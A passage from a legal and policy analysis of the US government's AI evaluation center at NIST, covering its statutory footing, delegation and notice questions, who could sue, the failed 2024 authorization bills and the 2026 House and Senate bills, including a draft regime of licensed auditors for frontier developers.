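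The plan does not fully settle the question, because Congress passed section 22A 70 years later and gave its powers directly to the Director and "the Institute". But the Director has general supervision of NIST under 15 U.S.C. 274, and courts presume that officials may delegate to their own subordinates. A federal appeals court in Washington stated that rule in 2004, when it ruled against the Federal Communications Commission for delegating decisions to state regulators, who were not its subordinates. By the same rule, the Director can let the center's staff run evaluations and hire an outside firm to do technical work, but should not let the firm decide what NIST will do.

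Commerce has used its organizing power on a larger scale before. In January 1997 it abolished two NIST laboratories and used their resources to set up the Information Technology Laboratory, according to a department order. That laboratory now runs most of NIST's AI evaluations. Its creation was at least better documented than the center's, because the order stated what Commerce was abolishing and what would replace it.

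The center's recent ties to the White House raise the harder issue of whether White House staff can exercise NIST's powers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The President may supervise the center's work, and White House staff may ask to see it. But the 1950 plan allows delegation only within Commerce, and White House staff are not the Director's subordinates, so they could not sign a testing agreement under (b)(5) in the Director's place. Some of the center's staff will reportedly move to the White House, where they could no longer exercise NIST's powers.

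#### Telling Congress

The NIST Act and the annual spending acts for Commerce both require notice to Congress. The NIST Act's general duty to keep two committees informed covers the center but sets no deadline and does not require approval. The spending acts have long been stricter. Under a standard provision, section 505, the department must notify the House and Senate appropriations committees 15 days before it reprograms money in a way that creates a program or reorganizes or renames an office.

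The center's opening and its two name changes look like events of this kind, at least if Commerce moved money to carry them out. The notices are letters that rarely become public, so it is unclear whether the committees received any.

A missed notice could violate the law. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the Pentagon had broken the law by spending money to transfer five Guantánamo detainees without giving Congress the required 30 days' notice. The usual consequence is a report to Congress and the President. Such a report would embarrass Commerce, but it would not dissolve the center or cancel its agreements.

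### Has Congress created the center?

The 2020 provisions do not give the center a statutory basis, because section 22A sets up no office inside NIST. NIST could therefore rename or close the center without breaching the section, as long as it kept doing its required work.

The House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), by contrast, provides that the Secretary "shall establish" a center inside NIST. It also requires the center's director to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of work under section 22A. This requirement implies that the center's work would overlap with that work, which gives some support to the view that section 22A already allows much of what the center does.

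Courts give little weight to the opposite argument from this bill and earlier ones, which is that Congress would not need to authorize an office that was already lawful. The Supreme Court warned in 2001 that failed bills are "a particularly dangerous ground" for interpreting an earlier law, because Congress may reject a bill for many reasons, including that existing law already covers the subject.

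### The "unlawful agency" argument

Paul Winfree made the best-known case against the center in an October 2024 National Review article, calling it an "unlawful" regulatory agency. His argument depends on claims about statute, money and regulatory power.

Winfree wrote that the institute had no authorization from Congress "to receive funding or even exist". No law names the institute, but a department head does not need a separate law to create each office. Winfree also wrote that President Biden's order established the institute, but the order does not mention it. This error matters because a body that existed only by presidential order would have much less legal support than a unit of NIST.

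The claim about money is weaker still, because it overlooks the $10 million that Congress let NIST use for the institute in 2024.

The claim about regulation also misdescribes the law, since the institute had no regulatory powers. Winfree partly concedes this by calling it a "'wannabe' agency". His main worry here is capture, the risk that an industry comes to control the body that oversees it. AI companies had just written to Congress in support of the institute, and Winfree took this as a sign that they wanted to choose their own regulator. That is a fair reason for Congress to be careful about giving the center regulatory powers, but being too close to industry would not make the center unlawful.

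A better version of this argument is that an office this important should rest on a vote of Congress, whether or not the center is lawful. The October 2024 national security memorandum told the institute to test at least two advanced models within 180 days and report its findings to the President's national security adviser, according to the Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024). Congress voted for research on trustworthy AI, but it is a stretch to say it voted for a body that checks the leading companies' products for the White House.

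Later events have strengthened this argument. The center's tests are legally voluntary, but a developer that watched Commerce restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026 may not feel free to refuse one. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's voluntary framework for advanced models a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the government had not published it by mid-October. The center does not run that system, but if refusing a test harms a developer, the lack of a legal requirement protects it less.

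Without a statute, the administration in office also decides basic matters such as who leads the center and whether it publishes its findings. ABC News reported that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing its reports.

Congress voted in 2020 and 2022 on the powers the center uses, and since 1950 it has left the organization of the Commerce Department mostly to the Secretary. If every significant office needed its own vote, departments could hardly reorganize at all. A vote on the center would also do little about pressure on companies, because that pressure comes from export controls and government purchasing, which Congress authorized in other laws.

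Winfree's conclusion also fits poorly with this better version. The article urges Congress to reject any bill to write the institute into law. But such a law would resolve the complaint that nobody voted for the institute, and defeating the bill would leave its status unchanged. To end the institute, Congress would have to forbid spending on it or pass a law abolishing it.

### Lawful, but in need of its own statute

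Most of the center's supporters accept part of the criticism. Brookings defended the testing as ordinary NIST work but wanted Congress to authorize the office permanently and fund a well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. The Center for AI Policy warned that a department-level decision could change the office's scope or eliminate it. When the office became CAISI, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said lawmakers now had to make sure it had enough "resources and authority", MacKenzie reported.

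This seems the most accurate view. The supporters are mainly concerned about stability, and the record since 2023 justifies that concern, because the center has changed its mission, lost directors and stopped publishing without breaking any statute. Transformer also suggests that a legal footing would help the center attract talent. That is plausible, because a researcher who takes a large pay cut to work for the government might want some assurance that the office will still exist in two years.

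A statute would not solve everything these supporters complain about. Officials elsewhere in government could still ignore the center's advice, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the House bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

### Who could sue?

No court appears to have ruled on whether the center is lawful, probably because few people, if any, have a good case to bring.

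A developer that volunteers a model has consented to the test, so it has no injury to sue over. Taxpayers generally cannot sue just because they think the government is spending money unlawfully. Members of Congress would also have difficulty suing, since the Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that six of them could not challenge the line-item veto merely because it reduced Congress's power.

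A company that receives a bad public assessment is a more promising plaintiff. DeepSeek or Z.ai could argue that the center's reports cost it customers, and courts accept damage to reputation as an injury. But the Administrative Procedure Act normally allows challenges only to "final agency action", which has to have legal consequences. In 2002, a federal appeals court held that tobacco companies could not challenge a 1993 Environmental Protection Agency report classifying secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer, because the report did not itself impose any legal obligation, even though it had seriously harmed them. The center's assessments don't impose legal obligations either, so a company would probably have to wait for an agency to act on one, for example by banning its model, and then challenge the ban.

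A constitutional challenge to the appointment of the center's director would probably fail too. The Constitution has special rules for appointing officials with significant legal authority, but the director cannot bind anyone outside the government. In any case, 15 U.S.C. 275 lets the Secretary appoint NIST's officers and employees.

If the government compelled a test, however, the developer would have an obvious injury and a final order to challenge, and could argue under the Administrative Procedure Act that NIST had acted "in excess of statutory jurisdiction". It might add constitutional claims about its property and confidential information, but it would probably not need them.

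### How a court would read the statute

A court that reached the merits would apply *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. For the previous 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

This matters less for the center's voluntary work than it might seem. The Court also recognized that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion in a statute's text. Judges then check that the agency has stayed within the limits and explained itself reasonably. Item (I) and the last item of section 2 are examples, because both depend on the Director's judgment.

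In September 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the Labor Department's use of a minimum salary in deciding which employees are exempt from overtime pay, because Congress had expressly told the department to define the exempt categories. In January 2025 another appeals court struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules. The commission had relied on its own reading of how the statute classifies broadband, and the court read the statute differently.

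Testing with a developer's consent is closer to the overtime case, because the Director would be using discretion that Congress granted on a subject that Congress named. A compelled test would be closer to the net neutrality case. It would also be harder to defend because, since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic and political importance. Deciding which AI models a company may release would almost certainly count as such a power, and section 22A contains no such authorization.

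## Why did the 2024 bills to authorize the institute fail?

In 2024, committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law, but neither full chamber voted on one. The bills had support from both parties and from the largest AI companies. Supporters ran short of time before the November election, then tried to add the institute to larger bills that Congress had to pass by the end of the year. Axios (2024) reported that a few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz of Texas, kept it out. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

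### How the two bills compared

The Senate bill was S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, and the House bill was H.R. 9497, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. The table uses the Senate text as the committee amended it and the House text as introduced, which the House committee changed only slightly.

| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
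|---|---|---|
| Place in the law | New section 22B of the NIST Act | New section 5304 of the National AI Initiative Act |
| Name | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Duties | Assess AI systems, support red teaming, publish security tools, and develop ways to test AI and detect synthetic content | Advance the measurement of reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety, and assess how AI could threaten economic or national security |
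| Funding | No sum for the institute | $10 million, for fiscal year 2025 only |
| Consortium | Required within 180 days, with yearly reports to Congress | Required, with one report within two years |
| Limits on regulation | No new enforcement power | No new enforcement power, and no agency may regulate a company using information it gave NIST for this work |
| End date | None | Six years after enactment |

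The Senate bill kept "safety" in the office's name but did not use the word elsewhere in section 22B. The House bill dropped "safety" from the name and used it throughout the center's purposes.

The House bill's requirement to open the center was also weaker. It depended on Congress providing money and had no deadline, while the Senate bill gave NIST 90 days. The House bill also allowed, but did not require, the center to evaluate AI systems.

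The bills handled companies' secrets differently. The Senate bill would have let only the institute and the company see material that the company marked confidential, and would have exempted that material from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. This would have protected developers more firmly than a memorandum of understanding does, but it would have kept the material from evaluators from other agencies who may now join the center's tests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* supported the exemption from disclosure but wanted an exception for national security.

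The nonprofit was more critical of the House bill's ban on using shared information to regulate, which it called "highly risky" because an evaluation might reveal something that required urgent action. The ban would have made it safer for companies to volunteer their models, but it might not have covered information from other sources. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department apparently restricted Anthropic's models after a tip from another company.

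### What difference the placement makes

Either bill would have created the office in statute, so the executive branch could not have abolished it without a new law. A section of the NIST Act has no more legal force than a section of the National AI Initiative Act, though the choice of which act to amend would have affected some details.

The original Senate bill proposed a freestanding law, but the committee's version would have put the institute in the NIST Act, as section 22B. That Act already uses "the Director" to mean NIST's Director, which answers the Future of Life Institute's criticism that the Senate bill didn't explain who "the Director" was.

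The placement would have made little difference for contracts. Section 22A's contracting power probably extends to the whole National AI Initiative Act, so it would have covered a center created by section 5304. The Senate's institute could have relied on NIST's general contracting power.

Placement would also have affected the budget, though only slightly. Section 22B would probably have fallen within the range of sections that NIST cites as authority for its research account. Section 5304 would have been outside that range, but Congress could have fixed this by citing that section in the next appropriations act.

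The House bill's end date matters more than any of this. If the bill had become law at the end of 2024, its section on the center would have expired at the end of 2030. The center could then have gone back to relying on NIST's general powers, as it does now. But opponents could have argued that Congress wanted it to close, a stronger argument than any they can draw from Congress's silence today.

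### The Senate committee narrows the institute

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178 on April 18, 2024. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, was her main partner, and three other Republicans joined them. The committee pulled the bill from a markup (a session for amending and voting on bills) planned for May, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2024). By late July, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, had filed dozens of amendments, including one that would have replaced the entire bill (Axios, 2024).

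The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by voice vote on July 31, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The committee's *Executive Session* (2024) shows that it first adopted a replacement text by Cantwell and Young. Under the original bill, the institute would have researched explainability, interpretability and privacy, and written guidelines for documenting data sets and models, keeping AI from violating people's rights, and tracking incidents in which AI caused harm. The replacement includes none of these among the institute's functions.

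A separate program for testing foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) originally listed bias and accuracy among the things to measure. The amended program dropped its references to bias and did not specify what to measure, but it still offered developers voluntary tests.

Most of the cuts to the institute's functions seem to have come from the sponsors' own replacement text, not from amendments by opponents. The sponsors may have hoped to win over skeptics, but the text does not explain the cuts.

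Cruz seems to have won some amendments at the markup and lost others. DLA Piper (2024) reported that he failed to remove the provision establishing the institute and failed to add a ban on presidential regulation of AI without an act of Congress. Transformer reported that several of his amendments passed, and the amended text contains two provisions that the Future of Life Institute attributes to him.

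One of these would have required the President, within seven days of enactment, to prohibit agency policies or guidance that encouraged certain ideas about fairness, including that developers should design AI to avoid unequal effects on protected groups and check for such effects before deployment. Section 22A requires NIST to support standards and guidelines for bias tests. NIST might still have described how to run one, but recommending that a company do so before releasing a product would have been risky.

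His other successful amendment would have required yearly audits of temporary fellows, who work for an agency without being federal employees, at any agency that used them to carry out the act. This matched his complaint that AI companies were placing former staff in government.

The text includes two more Republican amendments. One, by Ted Budd of North Carolina, would have kept China out of any US-led coalition on AI standards until it met its trade commitments. The other, by Young, would have created a nonprofit foundation that could raise private money for NIST.

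The committee did not formally send the bill to the full Senate until December 18, 20 weeks after approving it.

### The House committee argues about money and the name

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9497 on September 9 with Ted Lieu, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote two days later. According to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), members added labor organizations to the center's collaborators and added privacy and confidentiality to its subjects. The changes were small, but on privacy the committee moved in the opposite direction from the Senate.

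Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the $10 million figure so that Congress could provide more. She compared that sum with more than $100 million for the British institute and $50 million for the Canadian one, then withdrew the amendment to avoid disrupting the session. Lucas, who chaired the committee, thought $10 million was "more than enough" for the time being. He described it as a yearly amount, although the bill authorized it for only one year.

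Lucas also argued that NIST had spent only $5 million on all its AI work in fiscal year 2024. That figure is hard to reconcile with the $10 million Congress had let NIST use for the institute alone that year, unless NIST had spent little of that money.

Lofgren supported the bill but objected to the new name, which she thought could cause confusion at home and abroad. Her objection looks fairly minor now, because the office has changed its name twice without action by Congress.

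The differences between the two bills probably did not cause them to fail. Republican staff told FedScoop that they had left out the Senate's testbeds, prizes and international work because NIST could already do these things. Democratic staff thought the biggest differences concerned safety and misuse, but they expected to settle them in negotiations between the chambers. The Senate's restrictions on fairness policy might have been harder to agree on, but those negotiations never took place.

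### Who wanted a law, and who objected

On July 29, 2024, two days before the Senate markup, 50 organizations sent the leaders of both committees a letter in support of authorizing the institute. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, led the effort. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), which signed, the signers mainly argued that many businesses were holding back from AI because they worried about the risks of using it, and that voluntary standards would make adoption less risky. They also argued that a law would secure a continuing role for companies of all sizes in developing those standards.

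OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the House bill's supporters, along with the Center for AI Policy, which favored much stricter rules for AI. In October, the two groups that organized the July letter organized a second one, in which more than 60 companies and other organizations asked Congress to act before the end of the year.

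Cruz objected partly because of this support. In his opening statement at the Senate Commerce Committee markup, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he described the bills as "regulatory capture". He accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then welcoming a bureaucracy that would protect them from smaller rivals. He expected this to push innovation toward China. He preferred narrow bills aimed at harms that had already occurred, such as his own Take It Down Act against sexual deepfakes.

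He also associated the institute with President Biden. He argued that the bill takes Biden's instructions to NIST and "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", MeriTalk reported.

The text does not support the charge of "heavy-handed AI regulation", at least for the institute, which would have had no power to compel companies. The charge of capture is more serious. Large companies can afford to send experts to a consortium, and a voluntary standard that suits them may later become a condition of government contracts. But the existing office already ran a consortium with those companies, so it had the same problem. A law would at least have required reports to Congress on what the members contributed. Paul Winfree made a similar argument about capture that October and also claimed that the institute was unlawful.

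### Two attempts at the end of the year

Supporters had expected the full Senate to take up the committee's AI bills in September (Axios (2024)). But Congress recessed in late September until after the election, so the bills could pass only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

Leaders often use this period to add smaller bills to legislation that has to pass. The annual defense policy bill was the obvious choice because it had carried section 22A into law four years earlier. In September, Senate leaders had proposed adding 93 amendments to it, all backed by both parties and the committees responsible for their subjects (Akin's *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions* (2024)). This put Cruz in a strong position as the Commerce Committee's senior Republican, and after the election he was in line to become its chair.

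NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* reported that supporters still hoped to pass a version of the bill, possibly as part of the defense bill, and that Republicans were the most optimistic. Donald Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI gave the institute's supporters a reason to hurry.

Negotiators released the final defense bill on December 7 without a provision authorizing the institute. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had tried to agree on a set of AI measures to add, but the deal "didn't materialize", according to Axios (2024). Most of the AI provisions that remained concerned the military's own use of AI.

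The bill did, however, establish an AI Security Center within the National Security Agency, as the lobbying firm Franklin Square Group (2024) noted in its newsletter. The agency had announced the center in September 2023, about a month before the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute. Congress was therefore willing to write into law an office that the executive branch had already set up. It may have treated the two offices differently because the agency's center was part of national defense and had no connection to Biden's order.

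The last chance to authorize the institute was the year-end bill to keep the government funded. Axios (2024) reported on December 18 that this bill also omitted the AI bills their sponsors had fought for. Including the authorization might not have helped. The first version of the spending bill contained Cruz's Take It Down Act, but negotiators abandoned that version after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, and Congress passed a much shorter bill days later without Cruz's measure.

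The Congressional Budget Office sent its cost estimate for the House bill on December 18, more than three months after the committee asked for it. The same day, Congress finished the defense bill and the Senate committee formally reported S. 4178.

### What is documented and what is inferred

The official record shows that neither bill to authorize the institute received a floor vote and that both year-end bills left it out. The record also includes Cruz's reasons for opposing the Senate bill in July.

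The best evidence on why the institute was left out of the year-end bills comes from news reports. Axios named Cruz among "a few" Republican holdouts who kept the AI measures out. Cruz told Axios he saw the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach. Axios also reported that Senate Republicans chose to "walk away" from the AI package after the election, ending more than a year of work. These reports do not show which other senators objected to the institute itself, or whether any of them would have accepted a different version.

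Lack of floor time is a weaker explanation. DLA Piper correctly warned in August that the Senate would have little time for these bills. But a provision inside the defense bill does not need its own debate or vote, so the shortage does not explain why negotiators left the institute out. Lack of time may matter more for the House, where leaders could have brought up H.R. 9497 under a fast procedure for bills with broad support. It is unclear why they did not.

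Any account of how Trump's victory affected the bills rests partly on inference. Axios judged that there was "little appetite" for big changes before Republicans took control of Washington. That is plausible, because senators who disliked the bill could expect more power in January. It is less clear whether Trump's advisers asked anyone to drop the institute. But the election also gave supporters a new reason to act.

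Cruz's opposition, together with the approaching change of power, seems the most likely explanation. He had tried to remove the institute from the Senate bill in July and was still objecting in December, and the defense bill included a similar office elsewhere. But the institute might have been left out of a crowded year-end bill even without his opposition. Many unrelated proposals also failed, including two online safety bills for children with overwhelming Senate support.

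### The House task force

The House's bipartisan AI task force, led by Obernolte and Lieu, published its report on December 17, 2024, ten days after negotiators released the defense bill. The task force recommended that Congress keep the existing US approach of voluntary, industry-led standards, which the House bill sponsored by Obernolte and Lieu also followed. But the report was only advisory, and both bills lapsed little more than two weeks later.

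In February 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's order, Obernolte told the House Science Committee, "We're going to try again this year" (Baksh 2025, *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*).

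## What would the 2026 bills change, and how far have they got?

No bill to write the center into law appears to have reached a vote of the full House or Senate by early December 2026. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, has come closest, with a 29–0 vote in the House Science Committee on June 25. It would establish the center by law for five years, make testing part of its required work, and protect what companies share with it, but companies could still refuse to take part. A wider House draft would also have the center license auditors for the largest AI developers, and would block some state AI laws for three years. It met opposition as soon as it came out. Any bill Congress has not passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

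### Three versions of the center

Todd Young introduced S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, in the U.S. Senate on February 26, 2026. Maria Cantwell joined him, as she had on the 2024 Senate bill, along with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat.

Jay Obernolte's two House texts did not appear until June 2026. The first was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and the second was H.R. 9363. The first is a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before they formally introduce a bill. Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on June 4, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

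For H.R. 9363, the table uses the replacement text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) and does not include the committee's other amendments.

| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | Discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
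| Place in the law | New section 22B of the NIST Act | New section 5304 of the National AI Initiative Act | New section 5304 of the National AI Initiative Act |
| Home | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, with no unit named |
| Deadline to open | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Main job | Helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Measuring security risks and testing advanced systems | Testing, research and licensing of private auditors |
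| Power over companies | No new enforcement power | None | Can write binding rules and order audits |
| Authorized funding | None in section 22B | $20 million a year, fiscal years 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal years 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| End date | None | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

None of these names matches the center's current one. President Trump's order on "Super Intelligence" covers only non-statutory documents, so if Congress passed any of the three bills, the center's legal name would include "AI" or "Artificial Intelligence".

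The substitute text of H.R. 9363 also has two apparent drafting errors. Its new section creates a Center for AI Security and Innovation, but the table of contents entry has "Standards" instead of "Security". The section also directs an Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and "Innovation" to set up the center, but the official who heads NIST is the Under Secretary for Standards and Technology, the title used in S. 3952.

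S. 3952 would give the center the broadest voluntary role of the three. The center's 17 functions would include red teaming with allied countries, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, drawn up with the Labor Department. The bill would again require a consortium, with quarterly consultations and yearly reports to Congress. Entities controlled by the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea could not use the center's resources.

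However, S. 3952 would assign much of the testing for dangerous abilities to a program outside the center, a joint testbed run by NIST and the Energy Department. The program would give priority to risks such as autonomous cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. Developers could volunteer their models for testing. The program would end after seven years, while the center would continue.

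S. 3952 keeps one of the two provisions that Ted Cruz won in 2024. It includes audits of temporary fellows but has no section on fairness policy.

### What testing would look like under H.R. 9363

H.R. 9363 would make the center's testing mandatory. Under section 22A, NIST's Director "may" support research on measuring AI, but under the bill the center's own director "shall" evaluate advanced AI systems from the United States and adversary countries, along with security flaws and malign foreign activity that result from AI. The 2024 House bill only allowed such evaluations. If H.R. 9363 became law and Congress funded the evaluations, an administration that stopped them altogether would be breaking the law.

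Companies would still take part voluntarily. The director would have to set up a process for developers outside adversary countries to sign agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations of risks to national or economic security. These risks include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Classified testing would be a notable addition to the center's mission. The agencies that lead classified cyber tests under President Trump's June 2026 order would keep that role, but H.R. 9363 would give the center a legal basis for similar work.

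The duties apply mainly to a "covered artificial intelligence system", which the bill does not define. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would have to identify the characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. Section 22A has no comparable category, so this would be the first time Congress had told NIST to single out the most consequential systems. The executive branch could reduce the center's duties by choosing a narrow definition, though the director could also evaluate any other system they considered relevant.

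The bill would also address the complaint that other government officials ignore the center. The White House would have to include the center's director in any AI policy process that involves several agencies, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Attending those meetings might have helped during the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but the President could still disregard the advice.

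H.R. 9363 would give the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NIST, three months to appoint a qualified director, a job that no law now requires the department to fill. But the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal, so even if it had been law, the White House could have removed Collin Burns after four days.

Publication would also remain optional. The director "may" release evaluations, but would have to follow the review procedures of NIST's laboratories as far as practicable. The review requirement would give some protection against rushed or slanted reports, but would not prevent another publication ban like the one reported in June 2026.

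The Secretary could appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules, with salaries as high as the Vice President's, which is a little under $300,000. The center would no longer have to share NIST's 15 special appointments with the rest of the agency.

### What happens to a company's data

Companies now rely mostly on the Freedom of Information Act's general exemption for confidential business information. H.R. 9363 would exempt anything a developer gives the center for this work from disclosure under the Act, and the developer would not have to show that it is confidential. The center would need the developer's consent to make the material public.

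The protection covers information that a company provides, so it is less clear whether it would cover results that the center's own staff produce. If the center found a new way around an unreleased model's safeguards, the finding would reveal something about the model the company supplied, which would be a good argument for secrecy. But the director's power to publish evaluations is an argument against it, and a developer would be wise to settle the question in its agreement.

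H.R. 9363 would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. S. 3952, like the 2024 Senate bill, would instead let only the company and the center see the information. The House bill would allow intelligence or energy experts to see it and help with the tests, which seems more useful for biological and nuclear risks.

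The ban on regulation has the same drawback as the one in the 2024 House bill, because the government could not use an alarming test result to regulate the developer. It could presumably still act on evidence it obtained independently. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends partly on how many companies would volunteer without it, and five large developers had already signed agreements without such protection by May 2026.

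The bill would protect only the company that supplied the information, so a regulator could still use one developer's report against a rival. It would therefore do little to reassure a company in Anthropic's position.

### The instruction not to duplicate section 22A

H.R. 9363 would require the center's director to ensure "no unnecessary duplication" with activities under section 22A. The bill would give the center a separate law and leave section 22A in place, with all its duties and powers.

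The two laws would overlap a good deal. Section 22A(b)(1) allows NIST to support research on benchmarks, and H.R. 9363 would require the center to run a measurement research program "to understand and benchmark" what AI systems can do. The word "unnecessary" allows the center and the Information Technology Laboratory to work on the same subject when there is a reason for both to do so. Without it, the instruction to avoid overlap would contradict the rest of the bill.

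The clause probably favors the existing division of labor. The laboratory would continue with programs such as ARIA and AITE, and the center would test advanced systems for security risks. H.R. 9363 would require the center to "support" NIST's laboratories on standards, which suggests that the laboratories would lead that work.

A harder case would be a benchmark for hacking skill that both units could use. The center might build it to judge whether a new model is dangerous, and the laboratory might want it to compare models for companies that buy security software. Building two versions would waste money, but each unit would have its own reason to run the same test. The head of NIST supervises both units and could settle such disputes, which is one advantage of keeping the center inside the agency.

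The clause applies only to the center's director and would not require the laboratory to stop anything. Its only means of enforcement would be the annual report to Congress. That report would have to describe the center's goals, priorities and measures of success, so committee members could at least ask about overlap.

H.R. 9363 would also let the Secretary study whether the center should move to another Commerce agency or become one itself, and any such study would have to go to Congress. Moving it to the Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, would put the people who test models in the same agency as those who control exports. Companies might then be warier of volunteering, and coordinating with the work under section 22A would be harder.

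### Funding, the end date and the June amendments

The bill would authorize $20 million a year, which is twice the center's 2026 ceiling but less than the $27 million the President requested for 2027. The House often waives its rule against appropriating more than the authorized amount, but the rule could still make it harder to meet the President's request.

The bill would authorize funding through fiscal year 2032, which begins on October 1, 2031. But if it became law at the end of 2026, its section on the center would expire about three months into that fiscal year. As with the 2024 House bill, this mismatch could lead to a dispute over whether Congress wanted the center to close.

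Obernolte wanted $100 million a year but withdrew an amendment for that amount at the markup. Brian Babin, the committee's chair, said he supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress, Roll Call reported. Obernolte expected to have a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew an amendment to let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear.

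The committee did adopt three amendments to the substitute, all from Democrats and all by voice vote, according to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*:

- George Whitesides of California added a task to evaluate and track "autonomous artificial intelligence research and development", meaning AI that does AI research.
- Bill Foster of Illinois added the development of standards for AI agents.
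- Valerie Foushee of North Carolina added research on explainability and interpretability, subjects that the Senate committee dropped from its bill in 2024.

Whitesides's amendment may be the most important. If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, new abilities could appear faster than the center can design tests for them. Measuring how much of that work AI can do would give officials some warning. The Director could already support such measurement under the catch-all in section 22A(b)(1), but the amendment would assign the subject to the center by law. The information would be hard to get, because much of it is about work inside companies and the center could not require them to share it.

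Foushee withdrew another amendment that would have added assessments of AI's effects on child safety.

The unanimous vote is good evidence of support for a voluntary center, but the committee got it by putting off the questions of money and staff. Seven of the ten bills the committee approved that day would give NIST new tasks. One of them, H.R. 9333, would require NIST to set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems, with a national database. That program would be close to the center's work on vulnerabilities, but the committee assigns it to NIST as a whole in its summary. The President's 2027 budget, meanwhile, would cut NIST's laboratories.

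### How the discussion draft goes further

The discussion draft would make the center a regulator. It lists 27 duties, many copied from S. 3952, and adds the job of licensing private auditors to check the largest developers. It does not expressly place the center inside NIST, so the Secretary of Commerce could presumably put it elsewhere in the department.

The rules would apply to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Any developer of such a model with more than $50 million in annual revenue would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. It would also have to report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the center within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would face the heavier requirements. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer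 Protections for Three Years* (2026), the heavier requirements would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

For one of those companies, the system would work as follows:

1. The center licenses auditors, after checking that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate.
2. Within a year of enactment, the company publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hires a licensed auditor.
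3. The auditor examines the company's records, staff and systems, and judges whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough.
4. The auditor reports to the center, and the company sends its own response within 30 days. The process repeats every six months.
5. If the company breaks the rules, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that went 30 days without hiring an auditor could owe $30 million.

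A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways. These include help with making a weapon, an attack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

The auditor's standard is looser than it appears from these numbers. A company's precautions would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Auditors could reasonably disagree about both the benefits and the risk, and a developer that expected its model to cure diseases could justify a lot of risk. The draft would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This protection might persuade more firms to do audits, but it would weaken one incentive to do them carefully.

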